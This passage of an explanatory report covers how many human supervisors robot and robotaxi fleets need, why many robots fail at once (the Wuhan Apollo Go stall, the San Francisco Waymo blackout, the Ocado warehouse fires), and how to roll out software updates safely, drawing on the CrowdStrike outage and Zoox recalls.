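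*FleetScape* (2026) found that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds and that taking over manually took 38 seconds. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The researchers then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15. Earlier work cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* put the number at eight to twelve robots per person. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes tests by Olsen and Wood in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit, though it also reports that some tasks have no such limit.

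Real supervisors can handle fewer robots than the formula's maximum, because it leaves no time for breaks and assumes that each robot calls for help just as the person finishes with the previous one. It also treats the robots as independent, but a robot waiting for help in a narrow aisle may block three others, which then call as well. *FleetScape* allowed five seconds for the person to understand each new situation, which may be too little for a robot that has been out of sight for hours.

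People also find larger groups harder to supervise. *From One to Many* (2024) varied how many robots in a swarm were active and found that people rated the task as more difficult when more were active, particularly in longer sessions.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed how much help single robots needed while learning four manual tasks, and estimated that ten robots would occupy one person for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. Those percentages suggest that one person could look after 32 robots on the most demanding task and 117 on the easiest. But such averages can mislead. The researchers never ran ten robots together, and they warn that the averages don't set an upper limit on how many alerts could arrive at once or how long robots could wait for help.

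Helping several robots at once can still save a lot of time. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) compared one person guiding four robots in parallel with the same work done one robot at a time. With a limit of five minutes per scene, working in parallel cut the maximum time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, though the robots succeeded slightly less often and took slightly longer to plan.

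### Staffing a fleet of 1,000

Suppose each of 1,000 robots calls for help once every 10 hours and a call takes two minutes on average. The supervisors then get 100 calls an hour, or 200 minutes of work, which is enough to keep 3.33 people constantly busy.

Three people would fall further behind every hour. Four could do the work, but calls arrive at random, and a robot that calls while all four are busy has to wait. Call centres use a formula called Erlang C to work out how often this happens. With a workload of a = 3.33 and n people on duty, the share of calls that wait is

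A ÷ (A + B), where A = (aⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − a)

and B is the sum of aᵏ ÷ k! for every k from 0 to n − 1. For six people, A is 4.29 and B is 24.6, so 14.8% of calls wait. The mean wait over all calls is

0.148 × 120 seconds ÷ (6 − 3.33) ≈ 6.7 seconds

| People on duty | Time each is busy | Calls that wait | Mean wait | Longest wait if all 1,000 call at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 2 minutes | 8.3 hours |
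| 5 | 67% | 33% | 24 seconds | 6.6 hours |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 7 seconds | 5.5 hours |
| 7 | 48% | 6% | 2 seconds | 4.7 hours |

Six people would therefore cope well on a normal day, with about 167 robots each. The fan-out formula gives 600 ÷ 2 + 1 = 301 robots per person, or between three and four people for the fleet. With four people, two-thirds of the calls would wait. Keeping six people on duty day and night takes about 25 employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

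Some calls also need a person on the floor, for instance to pick up a fallen box. If 5 of the 100 calls need this and each takes ten minutes, a technician spends 50 minutes of every hour walking to robots and freeing them.

The last column of the table shows what happens when the calls are not independent, as when a blackout in San Francisco stranded many of Waymo's cars. A smaller fault can also overwhelm the team. If a Wi-Fi access point fails and stops 60 robots, and they all call when it comes back, the last one waits 18 minutes.

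More staff would shorten the queue only slightly. Giving many robots the same answer at once, such as telling all 60 to resume, would help far more, but this works only if they all have the same problem and none of them has a person standing in front of it. An operator can also reduce the number of robots at work before the queue grows too long. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or move sessions to another centre.

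### What operators report

Waymo told Markey on 17 February 2026 that it had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo's actual staffing ratio, which it treats as confidential, is different because some vehicles will be parked or charging at any given moment and the 70 agents include the team that deals with collisions and the police.

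Like the other six companies, Waymo won't disclose how often its cars get help, but its published figures put an upper limit on how much they can get. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars make over 400,000 trips in that time. Even if the agents work without a break, they can spend an average of less than two minutes on each trip. That is too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars, but enough for them to answer one short question on every trip.

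Other fleets have needed many more people per vehicle. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three driverless vehicles, but have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

Comparable figures for warehouse and delivery robots are hard to find, and those for humanoids tend to measure something else. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese maker of humanoids, reports that its robots performed 64,828 tasks during a six-day livestream from a tablet factory with a 99.99% success rate, which would mean about six failures. But the successes may include tasks that a robot finished after a person stepped in, so the rate doesn't show how much supervision the robots needed.

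In AGIBOT's next, harder public trial, on 2 and 3 November 2026, six of its G2 robots worked in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. The company counted 1,730 completed tasks, including 683 customers greeted and 147 coffees made, and judged that four of the six robots had passed. The restocking robot had fallen behind. The cleaning robot found a full bin during the night, left its route and went out of the shop, as IT之家's *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”* (2026) reports.

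AGIBOT's 24-hour shop trial with six robots doesn't provide a ratio of robots to people. The company didn't disclose how many people worked behind the scenes, according to Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026), which regards the event mainly as good advertising. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026) describes the night shift, from 22:00 to 06:55, as running without a human shop manager, although technical experts took part in the event as "mentors". The rival company Galbot connects its own unattended shop in Shanghai to a remote centre that monitors it and handles exceptions, according to Tropical Hainan's *Robot-Run Store Powered by Embodied AI Opens in Shanghai*.

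### When calls become rare

Better software reduces the number of calls, but an operator that cuts staff as its robots improve is less prepared for a mass failure. If each of the 1,000 robots called only once every 100 hours, two supervisors would be enough. Each would be busy for only ten minutes an hour, and about 5% of calls would wait. If all the robots then called at once, the last would wait more than 16 hours, three times as long as with six supervisors.

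The two supervisors would also get little practice with emergencies. If one call in 10,000 involved a trapped person, each of them would handle such a call about once a year. Calls may also get harder on average as robots learn to handle routine cases themselves. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but account for about 6% now, because its cars have learned to get round them.

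Researchers call a person who has lost track of what an automated system is doing "out of the loop". *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) studied this with 28 participants and eight real robots. The participants used an augmented-reality app to control single robots, a team of robots or the objects around them. The researchers looked at how the division of roles affected engagement and performance, and concluded that giving each person a separate speciality may not be best, because some overlap adds flexibility and may increase trust between operators. In a fleet's control room, this would favour letting two supervisors share a group of robots. But the participants had plenty to do, so the experiment can't show how someone performs after three quiet hours, or after a year without an emergency.

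The robotaxi companies try to prevent both problems in different ways. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, trains agents on recordings of real events and makes them recertify every six months. Tesla uses software to detect inattentive operators. The companies' letters contain no data on whether these measures work. A fleet operator could test them by simulating emergencies during quiet hours and timing how long supervisors take to respond correctly.

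## Why do many robots fail at the same time?

Many robots fail at once when they all depend on the same thing, such as a cloud service, a radio network or a defective program. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Such failures are rare, but adding more robots doesn't make them less likely. The two best-documented cases involved self-driving cars. More than 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan in March 2026, and Waymo's cars stalled across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

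### One failure in a hundred

Suppose a warehouse runs 500 robots around the clock, each robot fails once in 1,000 hours, and 1% of failures come from a cause that hits every robot. The fleet then has

500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 failures per hour

or one every two hours, and a technician can deal with them one by one. Each robot has a shared failure once in 1,000 ÷ 0.01 = 100,000 hours. Since all 500 have it at the same moment, the fleet as a whole also has one every 100,000 hours, or about every eleven years.

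| Robots | Single failures | Fleet-wide failures | Robots down at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | one every 20 hours | one every 11 years | 50 |
| 500 | one every 2 hours | one every 11 years | 500 |
| 5,000 | one every 12 minutes | one every 11 years | 5,000 |

The 1% is the beta factor from the stop-circuit calculation, applied to robots instead of channels. It is an assumption here, and operators don't normally publish the real figure.

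Many robots almost never fail together by chance alone. If the 500 robots failed independently, ten or more would fail within the same hour about once in 670,000 years. An operator who sees ten robots stop within an hour should therefore look for a shared cause before sending technicians to each one.

Even if each warehouse comes to a standstill only once every eleven years on average, a company with 300 of them would have a standstill at one of them about every two weeks. This assumes that the warehouses fail independently. If all 300 relied on the same cloud service, they could all stop together.

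### What robots have in common

According to Tech Brew, robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance on central cloud systems, so one fault there can affect a large part of a fleet. Many warehouses also depend on the cloud. During a major outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on 20 October 2025, Amazon employees posted that internal systems were down at many warehouses and that some workers had to wait in break rooms, CNBC reported. It is unclear from the posts whether the robots also stopped.

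The network between the cloud and the robots can fail even if both ends work. A power cut can take it down, because carrier robots have their own batteries but the Wi-Fi access points, chargers and lifts around them usually don't. The San Francisco power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The robotaxis therefore needed more remote help while their connection to it was getting worse.

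Shared maps, clocks and certificates are less obvious causes. If staff move a rack and the shared map still shows open floor, every robot will plan a route through the rack. Each robot's scanner should prevent a crash, but the robots will queue up in front of the rack. A wrong clock can make every heartbeat message look out of date, which stops every robot that checks the time stamp. A digital certificate, which proves to a robot that a server is genuine, expires at a fixed time, often the same time for the whole fleet. In December 2018, an expired certificate in software from the network supplier Ericsson disrupted mobile networks in Britain and Japan. Public reports of robot fleets that stopped for any of these reasons are hard to find.

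With a program defect, each robot fails when it meets a situation that the program handles wrongly. The robots fail at different times unless many of them meet that situation together, in which case the defect looks like an outage. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had passed school buses with flashing red lights, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

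An AI model can spread an error in the same way, since every robot runs a copy of it. Three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone near Burlingame, and California then barred the company from its freeways (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too. The state's motor vehicle department said the problem had come back after Waymo tried to fix it in the spring. It is unclear whether the error was in a model that interprets the scene or in ordinary code. If it was in a model, its return would be unsurprising, because engineers can't fix a model by correcting a single faulty line. They have to retrain it and test whether it now handles enough different construction sites.

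### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless taxis had stopped in the road, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 had stopped, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026). Some were in the fast lane of an expressway, with traffic passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other cars had hit some of the robotaxis from behind.

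*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and the 20-minute journey took almost two hours.

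The police gave only a vague explanation for the stoppage, a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 凤凰网科技, presents this as fact and adds that losing the link triggered a built-in response that stopped the cars where they were. It cites no source. The explanation fits the message in Lu's car, but the link to that car must have been working again by the time it drove off.

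It also doesn't explain why the other cars kept going. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), so the officer's figure is about one in ten. Perhaps only part of the central system failed, or many of the cars were parked at the time.

After the stoppage in Wuhan, China's industry ministry and other agencies suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Baidu took hundreds of cars off Wuhan's streets. The review ended in late June and permits gradually resumed, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By then Apollo Go cars had reappeared in Wuhan, some with safety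 drivers. In August, the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, linked the stoppage to a proposed road safety law with specific duties for makers of autonomous vehicles.

As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, and no official explanation seems to have appeared since. Other operators therefore can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness. Such a failure could affect more vehicles as fleets grow. Morgan Stanley estimates that China could have a million robotaxis by 2035, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

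### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The San Francisco case is much better documented, because Waymo and the city both answered a state regulator's questions in writing. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

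According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at the junctions and added to the congestion. The timeline combines the accounts of Waymo (2026) and the city. The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency submitted on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments.

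| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car in the way |
| about 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the normal level |
| 17:28 | City staff first call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
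| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about a car that is blocking a street near another fire |
| about 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of stalled cars reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor eventually texted Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine.

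Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. Some reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported this as 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and Waymo points out that not all the stops were related to dark traffic lights. It told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars. Waymo knows of two instances in which firefighters or police had to move a car, while the city found at least four.

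The number of requests, which Waymo blames, may not fully explain the slow answers. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Even if all 7,000 had needed a confirmation within the same two hours, at 30 seconds each, they would have kept only 29 agents busy. Waymo later said it had about 70 on duty, although these also serve other cities. The requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or something else may have slowed the answers.

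The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests several possible causes: a failed radio link, cars that rejected the agents' advice, or a poor system for deciding which request to answer first. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive won't clear such a jam if the car at the front asked last. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Waymo kept its service running for almost an hour after the requests surged.

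Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These measures should help in the next power cut, but other events can stop many cars too. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in the crowds after the fireworks and blocked shuttle buses, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make operators prove, before they deploy at scale, that they can clear stalled cars quickly and cope with surges in traffic.

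The city also wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and data on where cars stop and for how long. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised but would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The company had already told the state regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. That claim is hard to reconcile with the delayed ambulance. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers needed five calls and a text from the mayor to get a response.

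### Fires and blocked aisles

In a warehouse, one robot's fault can also spread to the others. The robots fail one after another, so this isn't a common-cause failure, but the result can be the same. Suppose a carrier breaks down in a one-way aisle where another arrives every 30 seconds. If a technician needs ten minutes to remove it, 20 robots will be waiting behind it by then, and the queue may have reached the next junction.

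The British online grocer Ocado has had the most serious cases. Its robots drive on top of a dense grid and lift groceries out of the stacks below. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided at its warehouse in Erith, near London, and caused a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reports that the London Fire Brigade sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters, and at first said the cause was unclear.

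The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but it stopped the whole site for about two days. The site normally handled 150,000 orders a week, according to Retail Insight Network, which is about 43,000 every two days. Ocado credits the limited damage to fire protection that it had improved after a fire at its Andover warehouse in February 2019. A faulty battery charging unit there set a robot on fire, and the building burned down over three days, Euronews (2021) reports. That warehouse had handled about a tenth of Ocado's orders.

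Splitting the software into independent parts would not have protected the Andover robots from the fire, because they shared a building. Installing fire walls and sprinklers, and placing chargers away from the storage grid, can reduce that kind of risk.

### What carries over from the road

A stopped robotaxi is dangerous mainly because of where it stands. In a warehouse, most of the traffic around a stopped carrier is other carriers, which have stopped too, and people can walk around it. A mass stop there usually costs money but harms nobody. A mass stop can still hurt people if a robot blocks an exit, leaves a dangerous process running, or falls when it loses power.

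The way the failures grew applies better to warehouses. Robots there that request help whenever they are unsure will also all do so at once if the lights go out or a sensor update goes wrong. Robots at the back of a jam also won't be able to move until someone frees those at the front.

Road cases also dominate the evidence because they happen in public. Passengers film them, dispatchers log the calls and regulators ask for figures. A warehouse operator may tell only its customers about a three-hour halt, so the lack of reports doesn't show that such halts are rare.

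### Working without the cloud

The most direct remedy is to let each robot reach a safe state without outside help. A carrier robot that loses its connection could use a stored map to finish the current stretch of its route and park where it blocks nothing. According to 凤凰网科技, China's draft safety standard for automated driving similarly requires a vehicle to choose a reasonable response by itself when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

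A fallback is also software that every robot in a fleet shares. If the Chinese commentary is right, the cars in Wuhan stopped in the lane because their fallback was designed to make them do so. The waiting cars in San Francisco also followed a rule that made sense for one car at a quiet junction. Designers therefore have to consider what happens if the whole fleet uses the fallback at once. For example, a fallback that sends carriers to parking bays won't work if five hundred of them have to share twenty bays.

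Operators can test how robots handle a lost connection by disconnecting an entire floor on a quiet night. The test should include the recovery, because robots that all reconnect in the same second may overload the server and bring it down again. If each of 500 robots waits a random time of up to ten minutes before reconnecting, the server gets less than one connection per second on average.

### Smaller groups

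An operator can also divide the fleet into groups, each with its own fleet manager, servers and network. The table applies this to the 500 robots from the first example.

| Arrangement | Some robots down | Robots affected | All 500 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | every 11 years | 500 | every 11 years |
| Five groups that share nothing | every 2.3 years | 100 | practically never |
| Five groups that still share a fifth of the causes | every 2.7 years | usually 100 | every 57 years |

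Splitting a fleet of 500 robots into five independent groups of 100 makes outages smaller but more frequent, without reducing the total number of robot failures. This is usually better, because when one group fails, the other 400 robots keep working and supervisors can keep up with the failed ones. Six supervisors who each spend two minutes per robot can help 100 robots in 33 minutes, but 500 would take them almost three hours.

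The last row is the realistic one, because groups with separate servers may still share a login service, a mains supply or a certificate expiry date. They normally run the same software too, so a defect in it affects all five. Some of these links are cheap to remove, for instance by giving each group's certificates a different expiry date. Separate servers and networks cost more and make it harder for robots from one group to help out in another.

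### Two programs instead of one

An operator could protect a fleet from a software defect by running different programs on different robots, or by running two programs that check each other on every robot. Either method works well only if the programs fail in different situations.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.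 In two cases, eight of the 27 failed at once.

The likely reason is that some cases are harder than others, and people who work separately still make mistakes on the same ones. Supporters of diverse programming criticised the experiment's methods, and short programs written by students in the 1980s are very different from the software of a modern robot. Still, the result means that engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two programs to get the chance that both fail together. Diversity can still help, since most failures affected only one program.

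AI models may be more prone to shared failures. Two models that learned from the same images will probably misjudge many of the same unusual scenes, even if different teams trained them.

A warehouse that buys robots from several makers gets some diversity without having to write any software twice, though the robots may still share a fleet manager. Robots from different makers behave differently in traffic, which can cause new deadlocks. Staff also have to test every change to the site with each type of robot.

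A second system that does a simpler job in a different way is probably a better investment than a second version of the same program. A laser scanner measures distance and doesn't need to recognise objects, so it can stop a carrier in front of one that the AI model wasn't trained on. A closed aisle still needs a physical barrier to keep carriers out.

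## How can a fleet be updated without losing control of it?

An operator can update a fleet fairly safely by trying the new software on a few robots first, keeping the old version on every robot and leaving the safety controller unchanged. This trial finds common faults but not rare ones, so the operator also needs a way to return every robot to the old version, including robots that can no longer connect to the network.

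Robotics has no standard procedure for over-the-air updates, which send new software to robots through a network. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) describes current practice as fragmented and lists staged rollouts with robust rollback as an open challenge. Robot makers publish little about their procedures, so the steps below come mainly from research proposals and ordinary software practice.

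### From the maker's computer to the robot

Suppose a maker of warehouse carriers wants to change how its 10,000 robots queue for charging. Its engineers build the new version and test it, first in simulation and then on real carriers. They can also do a shadow run, in which the new software receives a working robot's sensor data and calculates what it would do while the old software keeps driving. Without these tests, customers will encounter even the obvious errors in their own warehouses.

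Tests of an update have to measure more than whether the robot finishes its tasks. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a camera update that leaves a robot's success rate at 96% but slows its control loop. The slowest 1% of cycles take more than 128 milliseconds, up from 72 and over the limit of 100. At 2 m/s, a carrier travels 11 cm further in the extra 56 milliseconds. The paper recommends restricting the robot's movement and freezing the rollout at that point, without waiting for a collision.

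Next, the maker signs the update with a secret digital key. Each robot checks the signature to confirm that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it. Without this check, a robot may accept software from an intruder. According to *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the base stations of several Ecovacs robot vacuums did not validate firmware updates. CISA knew of no attacks, and by July 2025 Ecovacs had released fixes for all affected devices.

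A valid signature doesn't mean that the update works. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) therefore proposes also requiring that the test results be on record and that the update follow on from a version that the fleet's upgrade path allows. For example, if version 4 converted the stored maps to a new format, a robot that jumps from version 3 to version 5 might not be able to read its map.

The maker then sends the update to perhaps 50 robots. If it skips this stage, any fault that the tests missed reaches all 10,000 at once.

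Each robot should write the new software version to unused storage while the old version keeps running. A robot that overwrites its only copy may have no working software left if the battery dies halfway through. Some Philips Hue Bridge Pro hubs, which control household lights, stopped responding after a firmware update in June 2026, and Philips replaced them for free, according to Ars Technica's *Firmware update bricks Hue Bridge Pro devices; Philips gives free replacements* (2026). Replacement hubs are easy to post, but a carrier robot that stops working needs a visit from a technician.

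A robot has to restart to switch versions, and nobody can direct it during the restart. It should first park, put down its load and, if it is a humanoid, sit down. A robot that restarts as soon as the download finishes might be in a lift doorway at the time. The fleet manager should also limit how many robots restart together. If a warehouse restarts its 500 carriers 25 at a time and each restart takes three minutes, the update takes an hour, but 95% of the robots stay available throughout.

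After restarting, the robot checks its sensors, timing and settings and reports the results. A small start-up program that the update never touches should switch back to the old version if the new one doesn't start, or if the robot can't confirm within a few minutes that it is working properly. Without these checks, a robot may return to work with a fault or the wrong settings. According to TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?*, regular firmware updates reset Yarbo's robot lawnmowers to the same weak default password. Comparing the settings before and after the update would probably have revealed this.

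Finally, the maker either sends the update to more robots or rolls it back. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends comparing the new and old versions in every type of situation, on success, unsafe actions, delays, human interventions and energy use. The maker should set thresholds for these measures before the comparison, because a team that has promised customers a new feature will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

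The maker also needs a record of every change. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that updates a robot arm's skills one at a time, with a shadow run and a small trial before each full release. The system logs every upgrade, rejection and rollback, with the two versions involved and the reason. If a robot hurts someone during a rollout, investigators can use such a log to see which version the robot was running.

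### Bad updates that rollback misses

Automatic rollback works only if the drop in performance is large enough to detect. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested this by damaging three of 13 successive versions of a robot's learned skills with random noise. The system restored the previous version whenever performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three versions. It caught every damaged version in three of four runs, but none in the fourth, because the drops stayed within 15%.

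A 15% limit is loose for a large fleet. If 1,000 robots each do 100 tasks a day, their success rate could fall from 96% to 82% without triggering a rollback, and failed tasks would rise from 4,000 to 18,000 a day. A stricter limit would catch more bad updates but would also reverse some good ones after an unlucky day. The paper also recommends testing every version before release, because a rollback can happen only after robots have started using a bad one.

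Rolling back an update also brings back the flaws it fixed. If one of those was a security hole, the maker has to choose between that hole and the fault the update introduced until a third version is ready.

### What a trial with 50 robots can show

Suppose the 50 robots run the new version for 7 days without a fault, which makes 350 robot-days. If each robot has a probability p of a fault on any given day, the chance of seeing no fault in the whole trial is

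(1 − p)³⁵⁰

This probability drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 350, or 0.86%. The trial therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the fault rate is below 0.86% a day. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, that still allows up to about 86 faults a day.

Larger stages reduce the limit quickly, provided that they also pass without a fault.

| Stage | Robot-days so far | Upper limit per robot | Possible faults in a fleet of 10,000 |
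|---|---|---|---|
| 50 robots for 7 days | 350 | 0.86% a day | 86 a day |
| then 500 robots for 7 days | 3,850 | 0.078% a day | 8 a day |
| then 3,000 robots for 7 days | 24,850 | 0.012% a day | about 1 a day |

With only the first 50 robots, it would take 600 days to bring the limit down to one fault a day.

The calculation assumes that the robots in the trial are like the rest of the fleet. If 2% of the fleet has an older camera, a random selection of 50 robots has a 36% chance of including none of them. The maker should therefore include robots of each hardware version and from each type of site in the trial.

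Some faults also take longer to appear than the trial lasts. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days. If the new software can't handle the overflow, it will still pass all three stages, and robots that restarted on the same day will later fail on the same day.

At least one owner of a home robot has asked for staged rollouts too. In January 2026, a Yarbo owner wrote in the company's user forum that the robot had developed new problems after an update, and suggested that volunteers test new firmware for a month before everyone else gets it (*Latest App (3.17.4 and Firmware (3.12.0) Update Experience and Issues*, 2026). One complaint doesn't show how common the problems were, but the suggestion is good. A hundred volunteers would provide 3,000 robot-days of testing in a month. A month without a fault would suggest at most about 11 faults a day across the more than 11,000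 Yarbo devices that TechRadar mentions.

If an update fixes an urgent fault, a slow rollout leaves the last group of robots with that fault for three weeks. A maker may reasonably shorten the stages and accept a higher risk of a new fault.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The best-known failure of an update sent to every machine at once involved ordinary computers. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' machines, released a file with new rules for detecting attacks on Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then the file had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

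CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch. The rules were defined with 21 input values, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because the tests and all the earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never read it. When one of the new rules required a specific value there, the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The software that checked the file before release was also written for 21 values, so the file passed.

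CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The rule files didn't go through these stages because CrowdStrike treated them as configuration data rather than code. It has since started releasing them in stages too, and has given customers more control over when they arrive. If the file had first gone to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

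Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. To get the corrected file, a computer had to start and stay online long enough to download it. CrowdStrike's driver loads early during start-up, so many computers probably crashed again before downloading it. The company recommended using a network cable because it connects much faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to repair the computer by hand, and encrypted computers could also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, and about 99% of the computers were back online by 29 July.

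Robots also receive many files that engineers may not think of as software, such as maps, speed limits and closed zones. Any of these can stop a fleet, so they need the same staged rollout as code. Recovery could be slower than it was for the computers, because carriers normally depend on Wi-Fi and have no keyboard. Repairing 10,000 robots by hand at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. A start-up program that can restore the old version without a network would avoid most of that work.

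### One incident, 105 repaired vehicles

Over-the-air updates also let an operator fix a whole fleet after a single incident. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene where heavy smoke blocked the view and there were no cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed as a remote worker guided it. Nobody was hurt.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes what followed. The company investigated the cause and began developing a fix on 22 June, and decided on a recall on 7 July. As a stopgap, it then strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the incident, it released new software to all 105 vehicles in the fleet.

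In an earlier recall, Zoox verified a fix from 15 to 20 May 2025, installed it on all affected vehicles on 21 May and resumed service only after confirming the installation, according to NHTSA (2025). Zoox can confirm that every vehicle has the fix more easily than most robot makers can, because it owns and operates all its vehicles. A maker that sells its robots has to wait for customers to install the update, or install it without asking them.

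Some faults take longer to find. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers Zoox cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. The affected software was in use from March to December 2025.

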